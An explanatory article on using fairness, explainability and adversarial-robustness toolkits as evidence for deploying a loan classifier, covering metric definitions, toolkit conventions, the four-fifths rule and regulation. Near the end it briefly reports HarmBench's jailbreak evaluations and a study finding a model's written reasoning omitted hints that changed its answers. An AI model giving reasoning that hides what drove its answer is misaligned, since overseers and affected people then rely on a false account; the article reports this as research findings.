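# Fairness, explainability and adversarial-robustness toolkits as evidence for deploying machine-learning models

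## What the toolkits are and what assurance asks of them

Fairness, explainability and adversarial-robustness toolkits are open-source libraries that measure how a trained machine-learning model behaves. Fairness toolkits compare a model's decisions across groups of people, such as women and men. Explainability toolkits estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Robustness toolkits deliberately alter inputs and count how often the model still gets the right answer. Researchers at universities and at companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Facebook wrote the best-known ones between 2016 and 2020. Organisations now run these toolkits before releasing a model, and many cite the results as reasons for releasing it.

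Citing a result in this way turns a measurement into assurance, meaning evidence and argument offered to someone who must rely on a claim about a system. That person may be a member of a bank's risk committee, a regulator or a customer. How strongly the result supports the claim depends largely on choices that the libraries leave to their users.

### A loan classifier from data to monitoring

Suppose a bank wants a model to approve or refuse loans. Such a model is a classifier, which means it sorts cases into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". The work has five steps, which together are called a machine-learning pipeline.

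1. **Data.** The bank gathers records of past loans. Each record holds features (income, debts, years in the current job) and a label, the outcome that the model should learn to predict. Here the label is positive if the borrower repaid and negative if the borrower defaulted.
2. **Training.** A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels well. For each applicant the finished model produces a score, in this case an estimate between 0 and 1 of the chance of repayment.
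3. **Validation.** The team runs the model on records that it kept out of training, and chooses a decision threshold. Say the bank approves anyone who scores 0.60 or more.
4. **Release.** Engineers connect the model, the threshold and the code that prepares the inputs to the bank's application form.
5. **Monitoring.** Staff watch the incoming applications and, months or years later, the repayments, for signs that the model no longer works as it did.

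Most of the toolkits' numbers come from the third step. Suppose the bank has 1,000 held-out records, 600 of men and 400 of women. A confusion matrix counts how the model's decisions line up with the labels, and the bank can draw one up for each group:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves (true positive) | 378 | 192 |
| Repaid, model refuses (false negative) | 42 | 48 |
| Defaulted, model approves (false positive) | 54 | 32 |
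| Defaulted, model refuses (true negative) | 126 | 128 |

Sex is the sensitive attribute here, meaning the characteristic by which the bank groups people for a fairness check. The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive, which here means they repaid. It is 70% for men (420 of 600) and 60% for women (240 of 400). The selection rate is the share of a group that the model approves, 72% of the men and 56% of the women. The true positive rate is the share approved among people who repaid, 90% for men and 80% for women. The false positive rate is the share approved among people who defaulted, 30% for men and 20% for women. The model is right in 824 of 1,000 cases, but this overall accuracy does not show that it rejects creditworthy women at twice the rate of creditworthy men.

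### What goes into each kind of toolkit and what comes out

A fairness toolkit needs only a table in which each row holds one person's true label, the model's decision and the sensitive attribute. It returns rates like those above, along with the gaps or ratios between groups. IBM Research released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) in September 2018. The paper *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes the first version, which offered more than 71 metrics and nine algorithms for shrinking the gaps. The user has to state which label is favourable and which group counts as privileged, because the library cannot infer either from the data.

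Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, also dates from 2018. On the *Fairlearn* page of PyPI, the public index of Python libraries, its maintainers define unfairness in terms of harm to people. An allocation harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity such as a loan, and a quality-of-service harm occurs when it works worse for some people than for others. A group at the University of Chicago published Aequitas the same year, for policy makers as well as data scientists. It came with a "fairness tree" to help users pick a metric and a website where they could upload data for an audit.

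Explainability toolkits usually need the model itself, or at least a function that returns its score for any input, rather than just a table of past decisions. They also need a case to explain and often some background data, which are reference records that the method compares with that case. Many of their methods return a feature attribution, which is a number for each feature giving its contribution to that prediction. If the loan model gives an applicant 0.50 where the average score is 0.64, the library might attribute −0.11 to her debts, −0.06 to her short time in the job and +0.03 to her income, which add up to the difference of −0.14.

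Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin of the University of Washington published LIME, the first of these tools to spread widely, in 2016. SHAP followed in 2017 from Su-In Lee's laboratory at the same university and from Microsoft Research. Facebook (now Meta) released Captum in October 2019 for models built with PyTorch, a library for neural networks. IBM's AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), from the same year, combines several explanation algorithms with tutorials for different kinds of reader.

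A robustness toolkit takes the model, a set of labelled test cases and a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. It searches for small changes to the inputs that cause the model to make errors. It usually reports robust accuracy, the share of test cases that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, and it also returns the altered inputs that succeeded. For the loan model, an attack might raise the stated income by up to 5% and check whether refusals turn into approvals.

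IBM open-sourced the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018. It covers four threats: evasion (altering an input to fool a finished model), poisoning (tampering with the training data), extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (recovering facts about the training data). Matthias Bethge's laboratory in Tübingen released Foolbox, a toolbox for evasion attacks, in 2017. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, also in Tübingen, published AutoAttack in 2020. It runs a fixed set of attacks that the user doesn't need to tune, which makes scores easier to compare. In the same year, Croce, Hein and colleagues at several universities released RobustBench, a public ranking of models by robust accuracy that relies mainly on AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks image classifiers, so a bank cannot use it to see how its own model, built on a table of incomes and debts, compares with others.

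### Who looks after the code

In 2020 IBM passed its three toolkits to the LF AI Foundation, which hosts open-source AI projects under the Linux Foundation. ART joined in June, according to LF AI & Data (the foundation's current name). On 22 September LF AI (2020) announced all three as "incubation" projects and promised them vendor-neutral, open governance. ART moved up to the "graduate" level in December 2021, after showing wide adoption, contributions from several organisations and documented governance. These criteria concern the project's use and management, so they give a bank no reason to believe that ART's score for its own loan model is right.

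Maintenance affects the numbers more directly. SHAP's *Release notes* record that version 0.47.1, released in March 2025, fixed incorrect SHAP values for missing data. The error affected tree models (models built from chains of yes-or-no questions) under newer versions of scikit-learn, a common machine-learning library. A bank that had used the faulty combination to explain refusals to applicants who left a field blank could have wrong explanations on file, and the output would have contained no warning.

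SHAP is actively maintained, with several releases in 2026. PyPI verified the files of version 0.54.1 on 16 October. Fairlearn 0.14.0 came out on 7 June 2026, according to piwheels' *fairlearn* page, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already has an entry for 0.15.0. Captum 0.9.0 came out on 17 April 2026, according to the release list on piwheels' *captum* page.

AIF360's last release, 0.6.1, is dated 8 April 2024 on piwheels' *aif360* page, and PyPI listed nothing newer in October 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* page showed two commits (saved changes to the code) in a year and 210 open issues. OpenTrain AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* page, which also tracks related projects, shows new AIF360 code on 8 June 2026, but anyone who installs the released package gets the 2024 code. AIF360's instructions list Python 3.8 to 3.11 as supported, while the ready-built files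 for the newest SHAP start at Python 3.12, so a team that wants both will probably have to run them in separate environments.

ART's newest release as of June 2026 was 1.20.1, from July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* reports a security flaw in every version up to that one. The flaw is in the component that connects ART to Kubeflow, a system for running pipelines. When this component loads a model file for a robustness test, code hidden in the file can run on the tester's machine. In May 2026, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026) listed no fix from the vendor. Users can prevent this themselves by changing one loading option, and anyone who tests models from outside suppliers should do so.

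Software of this kind is often poorly maintained. Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, checked 62 fairness repositories for recent activity and found that only 20 were actively maintained. The Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data* listing of March 2026 marks none of IBM's three toolkits as archived, but that is weak evidence of active maintenance, as AIF360's release history shows. A team adopting AIX360, LIME, Aequitas, Foolbox or RobustBench should check the library's latest release and commits on the day of adoption.

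### Debugging, research and assurance

The same number can serve different purposes. A developer debugging the model uses the 10-point gap between men and women in true positive rate as a prompt to look for a cause. She may find that the data count parental leave as a break in employment, correct this and run the check again. The check is just as useful to her if the true gap was 7 points or 13. Much of the software is designed for this kind of work. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* page lists Captum's primary audiences as developers who want to improve their models and researchers who study interpretability methods.

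A researcher comparing two algorithms for reducing the gap wants to know which leaves the smaller gap. Bellamy and colleagues built AIF360 partly for such comparisons and included ready access to seven standard datasets, among them census incomes, German credit records and predictions of reoffending. A flaw in the data that inflates both results equally does not change the ranking, and no applicant gets or loses a loan because of the comparison.

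The bank's risk committee needs to know the size of the gap itself, among the bank's own applicants and for the model the bank will use to decide their cases. Publicity for the toolkits tends to blur this difference. In *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, IBM Research said it hoped AIF360 would "help engender trust in AI", and the OECD's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* page is part of a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Fairlearn's maintainers are more careful, writing that metrics do not capture justice or due process and that many fairness metrics cannot all be satisfied at once.

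Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, that ethical guidelines cover all of trustworthiness but do not measure it, while technical tools measure only single aspects of it. That seems right, but a narrow measurement can still be good evidence for an equally narrow claim, provided it meets three conditions that can often be relaxed in debugging and research.

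### What a number needs before someone can rely on it

Evidence has to bear on the claim it supports. If the bank claims that creditworthy women and men have the same chance of approval, the relevant gap is the 10-point difference in true positive rates, not the 16-point difference in selection rates. Measures are easy to mix up in AIF360 because Bellamy and colleagues designed the library to hold true labels and predictions in the same kind of data object. Its "statistical parity difference" metric gives a 10-point gap in base rates when run on the labels and a 16-point gap in selection rates when run on the model's decisions. A report that prints "statistical parity difference: 10 points" may therefore describe only the bank's repayment history and not the model.

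The number also has to be accurate enough for the claim it supports. The women's true positive rate was measured on 240 people, and with samples of this size, a measured gap of 10 points is compatible with a true gap of about 4 to 16 points. That is accurate enough if the committee's limit is 20 points, but if the limit is 12, the bank needs more records before it can say that the model passes. Measured robust accuracy is best read as an upper bound, because a stronger attack may find harmful changes that the first one missed and lower the score.

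Finally, the number has to describe the system that will run. A fairness toolkit doesn't need access to the model, so its result describes whichever program produced the decisions it was given. Suppose that after validation the bank's finance department raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70, and the model now approves 63% of men and 42% of women. The gap in selection rates is now 21 points, but the validation file still lists it as 16. The actual gap can also differ from the recorded one if the bank retrains the model on newer data, if a release script fills in missing incomes differently from the training code, or if loan officers overrule some of the refusals.

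The people in the bank's records may also differ from future applicants. The bank knows who repaid only among people it lent to, so its 1,000 records include nobody it refused, and the true positive rates of 90% and 80% were measured only on past borrowers. Future applicants will include many people like those it refused.

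## Deciding what to claim and which checks bear on it

"This model is fit to deploy" is too broad for any toolkit to test. It covers the model's accuracy, the lawfulness of its decisions, the staff who will handle complaints and much else, while a toolkit can only supply a number to compare with a limit. The bank therefore has to break the statement into narrower claims that a measurement could show to be false. For example, it could replace "The model treats women fairly", which is still too vague to measure, with "Among applicants who would repay, approval rates for women and men differ by no more than 3 percentage points".

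Software offers little help with this step. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts 226 tools by who uses them and which stage of the work they address. Most serve designers and developers during data preparation, modelling and testing. Few serve an organisation's leaders or cover the early stage of deciding what the system is for.

| Check | Settle before running any code | A testable claim about the loan model |
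|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Harm, groups, metric, tolerance | Among applicants who would repay, approval rates for women and men differ by at most 3 points |
| Feature attribution | The reader, and the decision that reader will take | Where a refusal letter gives debts as the main reason, lowering the applicant's debts to the average raises the score |
| Robustness | The attacker, and the change the attacker can make | Overstating income by up to 5% turns at most 2% of refusals into approvals |

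### Harm, groups, metric and tolerance

The choice of metric depends on the harm, so the harm has to be identified first. If the worry is that the bank will refuse women who would have repaid, true positive rates are a suitable metric. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* says that comparing selection rates makes sense if one assumes either that the data misrepresent the world or that they accurately represent an unjust world. The bank might make the second assumption if its loan officers used to give women worse terms, which made default more likely.

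Comparing true positive rates assumes instead that "repaid" in the records is a good measure of creditworthiness. Lending to someone who then defaults can also hurt the borrower, and a bank that wants to count that harm needs the false positive rate as well. The equalized odds difference covers both rates by taking the larger of their gaps between groups. Fairlearn's maintainers suggest it where the two rates matter about equally.

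The bank needs to choose which groups to compare with the same care. *Risky Analysis*, a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), describes "fairness gerrymandering", in which a classifier looks fair for each race and for each sex but treats a combination such as Black women badly. The bank also has to decide whether to compare people within categories. Fairlearn's guide gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men had the higher overall acceptance rate although only four of 85 departments showed bias against women, who had applied more often to the competitive departments. A bank could see the same pattern if one group applied more often for whichever of its mortgages and unsecured loans was harder to get. Testing every possible subgroup would not solve these problems, because the more comparisons the bank makes, the more likely it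 is that one fails by chance. The bank can also only compare groups it has on record, and data protection rules may restrict what it records.

The tolerance is easier to discuss as a number of people. The model refused 48 of the 240 women in the bank's records who repaid. At the men's rate it would have refused 24, so the 10-point gap amounts to 24 additional women refused. A 3-point tolerance would allow about seven. No library can determine whether seven is acceptable, so someone with the authority to answer for that decision has to make it.

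The bank should write all of this down before it sees any results. If it sets a limit of 12 points, the measured gap in true positive rates (10 points) passes and the gap in selection rates (16 points) fails, so a team that picks its metric afterwards can report either outcome. The common metrics generally conflict when base rates differ, so a team looking for a passing result will often find one.

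### The reader of an attribution and the attacker in a robustness test

A developer can use an attribution to look for a faulty feature, a loan officer to decide whether to overrule a refusal, and an applicant to decide what to change before applying again. An attribution divides up the difference between the applicant's score and an average score, and the model may respond quite differently when one feature changes and the rest stay the same. Suppose an applicant scored 0.50, with −0.11 attributed to her debts, and the approval threshold is 0.60. Adding back the 0.11 gives 0.61, which doesn't establish that ordinary debts would have got her the loan, though she could easily read it that way. To advise her, the bank has to run the model on her record with lower debts.

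Professionals misread these numbers too. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately say what the values represented. When the bank makes a claim about explanations, it should therefore state who will read them and, ideally, test the explanations on such people.

For robustness, the bank has to describe an attacker it could plausibly meet. An applicant can overstate her income on the form, but she can't edit her credit bureau record and doesn't have a copy of the model, though an insider might. A generic test that allows a small change to every feature includes changes nobody can make, such as a different age where the bank checks identity documents. It also misses large changes that are possible, such as a forged payslip that raises income by 40%. The bank should also say which errors count, because standard robust accuracy falls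 even when an attack turns a correct approval into a refusal, which few applicants would try to cause.

### The four-fifths rule

Many teams borrow a limit from US employment regulation instead of arguing for a tolerance of their own. Under the four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The bank's model fails this test because it approved 56% of women and 72% of men, a ratio of 78%.

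The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Justice Department and other federal agencies adopted the Guidelines on 25 August 1978, according to the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a rate below four-fifths for any race, sex or ethnic group "will generally be regarded" as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages the group. Kaye and Dixon point out that, under the Guidelines, smaller differences can also amount to adverse impact and larger ones sometimes do not. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), which applied the law to hiring software, called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb.

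The four-fifths rule helps an agency decide what to investigate, but a low ratio does not settle a case. The person suing must show that a particular procedure caused the disparity, and the employer can still win by proving that the procedure is job-related and necessary to the business.

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how computer scientists took the four-fifths rule, one part of discrimination law, named a metric "disparate impact" after the whole legal doctrine, and built it into popular toolkits. The metric usually comes with a pass mark of 0.8. Fairlearn's library can also compute the ratio, but its maintainers call the threshold wrong in many scenarios and say it has "no validity" outside US federal employment law. They also object that it encourages an unjustified sense of legal safety, because whether a result is fair doesn't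 determine whether it is lawful. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city of New Haven had unlawfully discriminated by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well enough.

The bank's model could pass without reducing the harm the bank cares about. If the model approved seven more women, the ratio would rise to just over 80% and the model would pass. But all seven could be women who went on to default, in which case the model would still refuse 48 women who repaid. Refusing twelve more men would also make the model pass, without helping any women. When most people are approved, a model can pass despite a large gap in refusal rates. For example, a model that approves 98% of men and 80% of women passes with a ratio of 82%, although it refuses women ten times as often.

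Fairlearn's "no validity" is slightly too strong, because a bank may choose 80% as its own tolerance if it can defend the number for its own loans and applicants. It can't cite a hiring regulation as the defence.

The regulation may not last. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed its own disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funding, according to McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025). *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule rescinding its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according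 to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The proposal has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and no news of a final rule had appeared by early December.

Rescission would leave in place Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which still allows private plaintiffs to bring disparate-impact claims. States also enforce their own laws, and the EEOC says its action would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. An employer would lose an official method for defending its hiring tests but would still face most of the legal risk.

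### How official guidance spread the same methods

Governments have recommended these measures as well. For *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon read more than 30 items of AI guidance from governments and international bodies, along with research from 2017 to 2023 that tested fairness and explanation methods. They found that 18 of the guidance items met their definition of an AI governance tool, which covers questionnaires and frameworks as well as software. Seven of the 18 (39%) mention, recommend or incorporate SHAP, LIME, the four-fifths rule, or any of three fairness packages that Kaye and Dixon linked to the rule: AI Fairness 360, Aequitas and BlackBoxAuditing.

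Their objection to the four-fifths rule is much like Fairlearn's, and they call its use outside US hiring "off-label", a term borrowed from medicine. They also argue that SHAP and LIME can mislead because both explain a complicated model through a simpler approximation. SHAP's results depend on which features the analyst includes, and LIME samples at random, so a second run on the same case can give a different explanation. They also cite research showing that people can manipulate LIME's explanations.

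A mention of a disputed method was enough for a tool to count toward the 39%. The seven include the US Government Accountability Office's framework because it names AI Fairness 360 as an example, and Chile's procurement terms because they say LIME could be used. AI Fairness 360 itself is on the list because the documentation for one of its bias-reducing algorithms cites a 2015 paper built on the 80% benchmark, though the library offers dozens of other metrics. Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, reported that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws", which goes further than the count supports. The review shows that disputed methods had spread into official documents, often without a warning. It did not test whether anyone who followed those documents got a wrong answer.

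Only one of the 18 tools appears to name the four-fifths rule directly. Kaye and Dixon find the reference in a fairness methodology from the Monetary Authority of Singapore. This case fits the bank closely because a US hiring rule had reached lenders in another country through their banking regulator.

The OECD's catalogue of tools was one of the seven, with 15 entries that involved the disputed methods. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns and was working on a way for people to report problems. She also said that it could not vet every tool and did not endorse those it listed. A listing is therefore not evidence that a method works.

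The wider problem persisted in 2025. Kuehnert and colleagues found that only 36.3% of the 226 tools they examined had any sign that their makers had checked them for usability or effectiveness, even counting a hypothetical case study as a check. That year, the World Privacy Forum was still urging the US government to support a repeatable way of testing AI governance tools.

### What the law and official frameworks require

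The European Union's AI Act classes the scoring of people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a bank in the EU would have to meet its requirements for such systems. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against those biases. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state in the instructions the accuracy level and the metrics they used, and their security measures should address adversarial examples, among other attacks, where appropriate.

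Neither article specifies a fairness metric, an attribution method or a minimum robust accuracy. The Act leaves such detail largely to technical standards. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

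The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework recommends that organisations choose suitable metrics, evaluate properties including fairness, explainability and security, and document the results. It does not set an acceptable level of risk. Kaye and Dixon quote its warning that metrics "can be oversimplified, gamed, lack critical nuance".

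Singapore's AI Verify, launched in 2022, comes closer to naming methods because it includes software. Kaye and Dixon report that it uses SHAP for explanations and that its pilot document also listed AI Fairness 360. AI Verify combines such tests with questions about the company's processes, but it sets no general pass mark either. Even New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires employers to publish ratios of selection rates, sets no acceptable ratio.

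So a bank has to choose the metric and the limit itself and give reasons a regulator could examine. It can't meet its responsibility by citing an official threshold from any of these texts.

### Classifiers and text generators

The three families of checks suit a model that scores each case and applies a threshold, as the loan model does, and a language model used in the same way. For example, the bank can give a language model each application, ask for "approve" or "refuse", and use the answers to fill in the same table of true and false positives. It then has to fix the prompt wording, model version and randomness settings, since changing any of them could change the decisions.

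Suppose the bank uses the model to write letters to applicants instead. A letter has no true label, and there is no selection rate to compare. The bank first has to sort the letters into categories, for example by having staff or a second model mark each one as discouraging or not. It can then compare the share of discouraging letters sent to women and to men, but the result depends on the marker's errors. If the second model wrongly marks 5% of neutral letters to men and 9% of those to women as discouraging, the bank will see a 4-point gap even if every letter is neutral.

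Researchers have built separate tests for this kind of output. *BBQ* (Parrish et al., 2022) counts how often a model gives a stereotyped answer, rather than saying it can't tell, when a question doesn't come with enough information to answer it. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou et al., 2024) changes the user's name in requests to ChatGPT and uses another language model to compare the replies. The second design is closer to what the bank needs, since its letters go to named people.

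Chatbots also need a different robustness test. An attacker who wants harmful output can rewrite the whole request, so it makes little sense to test only small numerical changes to the input. *HarmBench* (Mazeika et al., 2024) instead ran many attack methods on a fixed list of 510 harmful behaviours, used a classifier to judge the outputs, and reported how often each attack succeeded.

Explanation is the hardest to replace. Captum and SHAP can attribute the probability of a given output to words in the prompt, but a long letter contains hundreds of words, each with its own set of attributions. The model can also write out its reasoning, which is much easier to read but may not be accurate. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, mentioned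 the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases. A bank that gives an applicant such reasoning as the explanation for a refusal would be making a claim it has not tested.

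## Computing group fairness metrics

The loan model gives every applicant a yes or a no, so the bank can compute most group fairness metrics from the two confusion matrices it already has. Each metric requires some rate to be equal across groups. In the formulas below, TP, FN, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in one group.

| Metric | What must be equal | Formula | Men | Women |
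|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 72% | 56% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | TPR and false positive rate (FPR) | TPR as above; FP / (FP + TN) | 90% and 30% | 80% and 20% |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 87.5% | 85.7% |

Positive predictive value is the share of approved people who repay. It differs by less than 2 points between men and women, so with a 3-point tolerance the model would pass on predictive parity and fail on the other three metrics.

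Calibration within groups uses the model's scores instead of its decisions. If men with a score of 0.70 repay 70% of the time, and women with that score do too, the score is calibrated at 0.70. The full condition is

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a,

where Y is the true label (1 for repaid), S the score and A the group. To check it, the bank sorts its records into score bands and compares the average score in each band with the share who repaid, separately for men and women. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a weaker definition, under which the two groups' repayment shares at a given score must match each other but needn't match the score. A score that overstated everyone's chance of repayment by 5 points could pass her definition and would fail the stricter one.

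A calibrated score can violate predictive parity, though the two criteria are easy to confuse. Suppose 80 of 100 approved men have a score of 0.90 and 20 have 0.70, while 30 of 100 approved women have 0.90 and 70 have 0.70. If the scores are calibrated, about 86 of the men and 76 of the women will repay. These rates differ because more of the women have scores close to the threshold, even though a given score implies the same chance of repayment in both groups.

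Some very crude models are also calibrated. If the bank gave every man a score of 0.70 and every woman a score of 0.60, the base rate for each group, the scores would be perfectly calibrated within groups. With a threshold of 0.65, the bank would approve all the men and none of the women.

### What each metric assumes about the labels

Demographic parity does not use the true labels. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, call this an advantage in practice because reliable labels are often scarce. They cite the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which asks for this kind of comparison in its assessment framework when an organisation uses profiling to choose whom to investigate.

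Demographic parity does not distinguish careless approvals from careful ones. Fairlearn's guide borrows an example from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in which a company satisfies demographic parity by hiring from two groups at the same rate, but picks carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly hired group then performs worse on average and acquires a bad track record.

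Equal opportunity and equalized odds rely on the labels being correct. Bargh and colleagues find this assumption realistic when the label records whether someone repaid a loan, but much less so when it records a past human decision, such as whom a manager hired. Even for loans, the labels cover only past borrowers.

Predictive parity requires labels only for people the bank approved, so the bank can keep computing it as repayments come in. But it is a valid comparison only if a default means the same thing in both groups, which is false if worse loan terms caused some of the women's defaults. Calibration has the same weakness, because a perfectly calibrated score would predict how often women repay on worse terms, and the bank would then use that prediction to refuse them.

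### Fairlearn's 18-record example

Fairlearn's guide demonstrates its functions on 18 records in three groups, a, b and c, which is few enough to check by hand. Group a has four records. Two have a positive true label, and the model labels one of those positive. The other two have a negative true label, and the model labels both positive. Counting the other groups in the same way gives this table:

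| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| False negatives | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| False positives | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| True negatives | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Selection rate | 3/4 | 3/6 | 4/8 |
| True positive rate | 1/2 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| False positive rate | 2/2 | 0/1 | 2/3 |
| Positive predictive value | 1/3 | 3/3 | 2/4 |

The demographic parity difference is the highest selection rate minus the lowest, 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Fairlearn's demographic parity ratio divides the lowest by the highest, which gives 0.67. Fairlearn's equalized odds difference is the larger of the gap in true positive rates (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2) and the gap in false positive rates (1 − 0 = 1), so it is 1.0.

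The equalized odds difference of 1 is the worst possible value, and it depends on a single record. Group b has only one case with a negative true label, which the model classified correctly. If the model had labelled it positive, b's false positive rate would be 1/1 instead of 0/1. The three groups' rates would then be 1, 1 and 2/3, and the equalized odds difference would drop to 0.33. The demographic parity difference would stay at 0.25, since group c would still have a selection rate of one half.

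The model would look much fairer after turning a correct decision into a mistake. This is partly sampling error, because one case can't establish a rate. But the same thing would happen with thousands of records, because the metric improves as the groups' error rates get closer, even when the bank achieves this by making more errors in the better-served group.

### How conventions differ between toolkits

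Two libraries can receive the same records and print different numbers without either having a bug. Fairlearn treats all groups alike and reports the size of the largest gap. AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's and keeps the sign. On groups a and b alone, the results are as follows:

| | AIF360, a privileged | AIF360, b privileged | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
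| Difference in selection rates | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.67 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Average of the TPR and FPR gaps | −0.45 | +0.45 | 0.55 |
| Larger of the TPR and FPR gaps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The sign shows which group the model selects less often, which Fairlearn's single number does not. But the sign depends on how the groups are coded. In AIF360's scikit-learn version, the function for average odds difference assumes by default that the privileged group is coded 1. If the bank codes women as 1 and men as 0 and doesn't change this setting, the result changes from −0.10 to +0.10, and a rule that flags only negative values would miss the disparity.

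The average odds difference has a more serious problem, because gaps of opposite sign offset each other. AIF360 averages the signed gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate. With b privileged, these gaps are +1.0 and −0.1, and their average is 0.45. Gaps of equal size and opposite sign cancel completely. Suppose the bank's model approved 80% of creditworthy women and 90% of creditworthy men, along with 30% of the women who default and 20% of the men who default. Its error rates would be higher for women among both creditworthy applicants and defaulters, but the average odds difference would be (0.10 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.

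Fairlearn's developers discussed this problem in *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, when a contributor proposed adding the metric. One maintainer noted that the signs could "cancel out" in AIF360's version, and another was very surprised that AIF360 allowed it. They settled on an option that averages the sizes of the gaps, which gives 0.55 here. The current Fairlearn documentation still lists the larger gap as the default. One participant said he would generally advise people to compute the two error rates separately. This is better because anyone who has both rates can calculate any of these summaries.

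*About Algorithmic Fairness*, from the investment firm Fidelity, documents a third version of average odds for the firm's Jurity library, with the sign of the true positive gap reversed. On groups a and b this gives 0.55, which matches Fairlearn's result only by coincidence. The bank's actual model approves women at a rate 10 points lower than men, both among those who repay and among those who default. These gaps cancel under Jurity's documented formula, so the model scores 0, while AIF360 gives −0.10. Jurity's formula can therefore give 0 for a model that is stricter with women, and AIF360's can do so for one that is less accurate for them.

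With more than two groups, the user must also choose how to compare them. AIF360 compares one privileged side with one unprivileged side, so a user with three groups must run several comparisons or pool some groups. If the user treats group a as privileged and pools b with c, the pooled false positive rate is 2/4, and the equalized odds difference falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Fairlearn can compare each group's rate with the rate for the whole dataset instead of comparing the highest group rate with the lowest. The overall false positive rate is 4/6, so the equalized odds difference is then 0.67.

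These differences matter when a policy sets a limit without naming a function. AIF360 now has an equalized odds difference that matches Fairlearn's on two groups, but Bellamy and colleagues highlighted the average odds difference in 2018, and older tutorials and scripts may still compute it. Readers can interpret a result only if it is reported with the function's name, its settings and the rate for each group.

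### Why base rates set the metrics against each other

A group's selection rate depends on its base rate as well as on how the model treats people. The bank approves some of the people who would repay and some of those who would default, so

selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p),

where p is the base rate. For men this is 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.72, and for women 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.56.

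If the bank achieves equalized odds by giving women the men's true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and false positive rate (FPR) of 30%, women's selection rate rises to 66%, still 6 points below the men's. The gap equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between TPR and FPR: (0.70 − 0.60) × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.06. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case, people who would default are as likely to be approved as people who would repay, so the model is no better than random selection at telling them apart.

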